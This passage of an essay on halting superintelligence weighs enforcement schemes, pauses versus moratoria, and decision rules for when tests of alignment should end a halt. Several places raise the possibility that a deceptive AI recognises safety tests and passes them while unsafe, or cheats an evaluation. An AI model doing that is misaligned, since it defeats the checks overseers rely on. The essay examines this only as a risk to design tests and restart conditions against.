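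### Building the brakes before using them

Most of these costs come from using restraint, not from having the ability to use it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", so that people could stop if stronger evidence showed they needed to. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch follows the same reasoning.

Suppose that p is 0.7, but new evidence will soon move it to either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. A halt would hold with a probability of 0.6 under today's enforcement and 0.9 under better enforcement. If p rises, the government builds, which is worth 90. If p falls, it halts for a perfect test, which is worth 54 under today's enforcement and about 70 under better enforcement. Better enforcement therefore adds about 8 points on average, even though the government has not yet decided to halt and may never do so.

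Chip tracking and inspections would add nothing if p were sure to stay above about 0.79, because the government would then build superintelligence even with the better enforcement. The calculation also assumes that the evidence arrives before it is too late to stop. And a system of tracking and inspections could be misused as soon as it existed, so its use needs limits.

This idea appeals to people who are undecided about a halt. Thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI research, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

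Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, sees little hope now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, because China and the United States each believe they must outdo the other. He proposes an international body that would set safety standards, which governments would write into their own laws. The body would certify countries that met the standards, and its members would trade advanced AI technology only with those countries. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed a similar scheme, modelled on the organisations that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering.

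The model for enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It checks whether each country's laws and regulators prevent money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on grey or black lists. Banks then avoid those countries because they fear fines and losing access to dollars. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

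An AI body could use the chip supply chain in a similar way. The Netherlands could refuse to export its chipmaking machines to a listed country, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips. The standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and could let AI systems improve themselves only under strict supervision and in ways people can stop. Trager thinks that governments could set up the body within months, and that Beijing and Washington would probably join if their trading partners did.

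This seems a much more realistic first step than a worldwide halt, but it would do less to raise h. Public laws are easy to check, but checking them wouldn't expose a secret government project. Trager would also collect data from cloud providers and leading developers, but that data might not cover such a project either. Blacklisting a small country that depends on foreign banks is also much easier than blacklisting the United States or China, which supply much of the technology other countries want to buy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that even a conditional pause among the few leading builders would fail, because neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to observe it.

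### Halts that become permanent

A halt can also fail by lasting too long. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to abandon nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. But biologists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed most of them after agreeing on safety rules the following year.

If alignment works but the halt on superintelligence never ends, people get 60 instead of 90. With p at 0.7, a perfect test and a halt that is certain to hold, halting beats building unless the chance of getting stuck this way is above about 52%. If h is 0.9, the limit falls to 32%.

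Much depends on whether a halt ends or continues if nobody makes a decision. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He prefers a moratorium because humanity has not shown that it can build superintelligence safely or that anyone has the legitimacy to do so.

A moratorium may continue after researchers have solved alignment, which loses 30 points, while a pause may expire when alignment would still fail, which loses 60 points if someone then builds. If the two mistakes are equally likely in the situations where they could occur, the moratorium is the better default when p is below two-thirds, because 30p is then less than 60(1 − p). More generally, if a lasting ban is worth v and a delayed success is worth 90, the moratorium is better when p is below v/90.

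The dividing line is therefore one-third for someone who values a lasting ban at 30, and about 3% using Bostrom's life expectancies. It also depends on how hard a moratorium is to end. With the original payoffs, the line falls from two-thirds to one-half if a moratorium is twice as likely to outlast its purpose as a pause is to expire too soon.

Ord recognises that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race when it ends. But he thinks a moratorium could also become easier to maintain, as investors stopped betting on superintelligence and people came to see building it as wrong. Many intellectuals a century ago expected societies to use eugenics once they had the technology. Societies now have much of it, and Ord thinks they mostly don't use it that way because they stopped wanting to.

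A norm that strong would raise h without much surveillance, but it would also make the ban harder to lift if alignment succeeded. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he warns against requiring formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement before a halt can end. He would prefer rules that apply at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet. He also doubts that a permanent ban is possible, because enforcement would be too imperfect. If he is right, someone would eventually build superintelligence despite the ban, and the benefits would be lost for good only if that system was misaligned.

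A fixed end date makes a halt less likely to become permanent, but may not match the progress of the research. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, which implies an even chance that such AI would arrive in the last two years of the delay or later. The halt could then expire while most of the relevant systems are still too new for anyone to have studied them.

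## Whether a plan to learn first will be carried out

Even if a halt lasts its full term, the research done during it is of no use to the decision if the government would make the same choice whatever the results. In the calculations that favoured waiting, the government builds after a good test result and keeps the ban after a bad one. Whether a government would do so depends on its decision rule, and some cautious rules make it surprisingly unlikely. To keep this question separate from the risk of a breach, suppose again that the ban is certain to hold, so a lasting ban is worth 60.

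### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected value for someone with a single probability distribution. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, cites an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

The proof is short. Suppose the evidence could turn out in several ways, E₁ to Eₙ, and let V(a | Eₖ) be the expected value of option a after result Eₖ. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one option for all the results, and can expect at most

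max over a of Σ P(Eₖ) V(a | Eₖ).

Someone who looks first can pick a different option for each result, and can expect

Σ P(Eₖ) [max over a of V(a | Eₖ)].

The option that is best without evidence, a*, is still available after any result, so the best option then is at least as good as a*. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing a* immediately, and it is worth more if some possible result would make another option better than a*.

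For example, let p be 0.7 and suppose a free test is right 80% of the time. Building without the test is worth 70. With the test, people build if the system passes and keep the ban if it fails, which is worth 0.56 × 100 + 0.38 × 60 = 78.8. This is an average, and the test can still lead to a worse outcome in some cases. One safe system in five would fail it, and people would then lose 40 points by keeping the ban.

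Evidence is free in Good's sense only if gathering it leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel, which isn't free because it spoils the book. Evidence from a halt isn't free either, because the delay lowers the payoff of a success from 100 to 90. This reduces the value of testing to 73.2, which is still more than 70.

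### When evidence widens the range

For someone with a credal set, an observation can make a credence less precise whatever its result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call this dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* and illustrate it with two coin tosses. Each toss has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, but you have no idea how the tosses are linked. The second might always match the first, never match it, or match it with any probability in between.

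Before the first toss, your credence that the second will land heads is 0.5. Suppose the first lands heads. The second will then land heads if the tosses always match and tails if they always differ, so your credence now ranges from 0 to 1. It would have the same range if the first had landed tails. You therefore know in advance that seeing the first toss will replace your exact credence about the second with complete ignorance.

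In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argues that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. You never knew how the tosses were linked, but you couldn't see that from the figure of 0.5. That seems right, but the wider range can still change what a cautious person does next.

Dilation happens only when people are unsure which way the evidence points. It can't happen if every distribution in the credal set implies that a pass makes alignment more likely, as with a test known to be 80% accurate. But a deceptive system might pass some tests more easily than an honest one, which is a realistic worry because current models increasingly recognise tests.

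### Refusing to look

Bradley and Steele show how dilation can make someone pay to avoid evidence. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in either urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

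If you first learn which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Gamma-maximin compares options by their lowest expected value, so you would then decline the bet and get 0. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount up to 1 not to learn which urn it is. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described a similar case in 2008.

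The same thing can happen with superintelligence. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.7 and that half of all systems would pass a free test, but disagrees about whether a pass indicates alignment or skill at pretending to be aligned. The credences after a pass and after a fail must average 0.7, so each could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Without the test, building is worth 70 and the ban 60, so a government following gamma-maximin builds. After either result, building might be worth only 40, so the government keeps the ban.

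A government that doesn't foresee this will plan to test and then build, but will abandon the plan whatever the result. One that does foresee it will give up as much as 10 points to avoid the test. This doesn't happen if the credence can't fall below 0.6 after either result, because the government would then build with or without the test.

Bradley and Steele explain such cases by treating the credal set as a committee. One member might be sure that every system that passes the test is aligned, and another that every system that fails is aligned. If either could make the later choice alone, testing would be worth 80 to that member. But if the committee keeps the ban whenever any member expects building to do worse than the ban, both know that testing will lead to the ban and a payoff of 60, so both would rather build without testing.

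Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use such results against the view that it is rational to dislike unknown odds. They argue that this view leads people to avoid information and to be influenced by sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown.

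Maximality, which rejects an option only if another does better under every distribution, has a milder version of the problem. Bradley and Steele prove that it sometimes permits people to refuse free evidence but never requires them to. For each distribution, the best option after each result is still permitted, so looking at the evidence could turn out at least as well as not looking. They argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can improve on this.

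### How many passes would end a halt?

Dilation is not the only way a test can fail to affect the decision. Let p range from 0.1 to 0.9, and suppose a halt produces one test that everyone agrees is 80% accurate. If the system passes, the lowest credence rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31,

and the highest rises to 0.97. Building after the halt gives 90 if alignment works, so it is now worth somewhere between 28 and 88, while keeping the ban is worth 60. A government following gamma-maximin compares the 28 with the 60 and keeps the ban. It would also keep the ban after a fail, so the halt amounts to a permanent ban. If the research costs anything, the government should prohibit superintelligence from the start.

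Building becomes the choice only when the lowest credence that alignment works exceeds 60/90, or two-thirds. Each passed test multiplies the odds that alignment works by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two independent passes raise odds of 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a credence of 0.64, which is just short of the threshold. A third pass in a row raises the credence to 0.88, which makes building worth at least 79. To reach the threshold with a single test, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 18, which requires an accuracy of about 95%.

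| Lowest reasonable p | Lowest credence after one pass | Passes in a row needed to build | Accuracy needed from a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 3 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2 | 89% |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 1 | 75% |

Someone with a single p of 0.5 would build after one passed test, because their credence would rise to 0.8. The government following gamma-maximin would also build after one pass if a lasting ban were worth less than about 28. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, the ban is worth 99.7 and even certain success after the halt is worth only 90, so no test result could justify building.

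If the range includes a p of 0, no number of passes can raise its lower end. Philosophers call this inertia. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis found that wide credal sets cause problems even when evidence can still change them. They had computer programs bet on a coin of unknown bias over 1,000 games, and the programs saw four more tosses before each game. One program used a single distribution and maximised expected winnings, while the others used credal sets with nine different decision rules.

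The program with the single distribution won significantly more on average. It was also better at avoiding overall losses, which is surprising because people often defend credal sets as the cautious choice. The other programs changed their credences more slowly, so they more often bet on the wrong side or didn't bet when they could have won.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni objects to this kind of comparison. He argues that average results on simple problems don't show which beliefs are rational, because someone first has to decide which simple problems resemble the real one. A thousand small bets on a coin are indeed a poor model of one irreversible choice. But the programs lost money because they responded slowly to evidence, and the same slow response keeps the ban in place after a pass.

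DiGiovanni also warns that researching the tractable parts of a question may be futile if the answer also depends on parts that remain intractable, such as whether a test would still work on a superintelligence.

### Building whatever the test shows

Maximality has the opposite weakness, because it lets a government halt, run the test and build regardless of the result. After one failed test, p ranges from 0.03 to 0.69, so building is worth between 2 and 62. Maximality still permits building because 62 is more than 60, and it also permits building after a pass. But a government that builds either way would have done better to build at once, which gives 100 instead of 90 if alignment works and the same 0 if it fails. If the test were more than about 82% accurate, a single fail would rule out building.

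This has the same structure as Elga's argument for single probabilities, in which someone with a wide credal set may refuse both of two bets that together guarantee a profit. Elga considers several ways to forbid refusing both without giving up credal sets.

One proposal is that acting narrows a person's credences, so someone who rejects the first bet would become confident enough to accept the second. Elga replies that putting on a rain poncho would then also have to make a person more confident of rain, although choosing a poncho is not evidence about the weather. Similarly, a government should not become more pessimistic about alignment merely because it has halted development.

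Another proposal is to make a plan and keep to it. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has rejected the first bet and is now offered the second, and in another she is only ever offered the second. The second bet has the same consequences for her in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one and not the other. He compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors. For the same reason, he rejects judging whole sequences of actions. Defenders of "resolute choice" reply that people who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want.

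Elga's objection is weaker for governments than for Sally, who loses nothing by breaking her plan. If countries agree to halt because they expect certain tests to decide what happens next, a government that ignores the results loses the other countries' trust and may cause the halt to collapse.

People can also anticipate their later choices when deciding what to do now, which leads someone following gamma-maximin to take both of Elga's bets. But Elga (2012) notes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule then sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Looking ahead helps less under maximality, because when the rule permits several later choices, nobody can predict which one people will make.

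Acting on the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem either. In the errata, Elga credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that someone who does this may not behave like anyone with a single probability. In the test for superintelligence, for example, the middle of the range starts at 0.5, and updating that figure after a pass gives 0.8, which favours building. But the middle of the updated range is 0.64, which favours the ban.

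### Fixing the restart conditions

Bradley and Steele compare someone who plans ahead with Odysseus, who knows that the Sirens' song will make him jump overboard and has his crew tie him to the mast. He treats his later self as somebody he can't control. A government planning a long halt has even more reason to treat its future decisions as outside its control, since different people will probably be in office when the research results arrive. Before the research starts, it could set the conditions for building superintelligence and make another body responsible for applying them.

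The following table compares several conditions, assuming the tests are 80% accurate and make independent mistakes. The ban stays in place unless the system meets the condition.

| Policy | Value at p = 0.1 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Permanent ban | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt, build after one pass in one test | 51.6 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| Halt, build after two passes in two tests | 59.8 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
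| Halt, build after three passes in three tests | 61.1 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| Halt, keep testing until passes lead fails by three | 62.2 | 80.7 | 86.9 |

Requiring three passes in three tests is better than a permanent ban for anyone whose p is above about 0.03. At a p of 0.7, it is also slightly better than building now. A pessimist and a moderate optimist could therefore both accept this condition, although someone with a p of 0.9 would still rather build now.

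The main drawback of requiring a system to pass all three tests is that a safe system does so only 51% of the time. Testing until passes outnumber fails by three would eventually approve every safe system and only about 1.6% of unsafe ones. This takes five tests on average for a safe system, and the table doesn't include the extra delay.

The conditions have to specify how failed tests count and whether a retrained system starts again from zero. If developers could keep trying until a system passed three tests in a row, they would eventually get approval for every unsafe system too, after about 155 tests on average.

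The conditions also have to cover the tests themselves. If the lowest p is 0.1 and there is more than about a 2% chance that an unsafe system could recognise the tests and pass them all, then no unbroken run of passes, however long, would justify building under gamma-maximin. The conditions could therefore require the tests to find a set share of the flaws planted in other models.

A body with a duty to apply the conditions would also reduce the risk that a later government misreads the evidence. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's theorem assumes people are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Without that certainty, rationality can require them to refuse free information. In the example of the free test with p at 0.7, a later government might build after a fail and keep the ban after a pass. If the chance of this is above about 32%, it is better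 to build without the test.

Giving this body no discretion would be dangerous, because researchers might discover after the third pass that the system had cheated. The body should be able to cancel results on grounds set out beforehand, such as proof that a system recognised the test. But if it could cancel them for any reason, people who wanted a permanent ban could extend the halt indefinitely.

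"Until it is safe" would be a poor condition for restarting, because one government could take it to mean one pass and another could take it to mean ten. Someone with a p of 0.7 might support a halt because they expect to build after one pass, which is worth 73.2 to them. If the people in charge later followed gamma-maximin with a lowest p of 0.1, one pass would not be enough, and the supporter would get a permanent ban worth 60. If the supporter had expected this, they would have voted to build at once.
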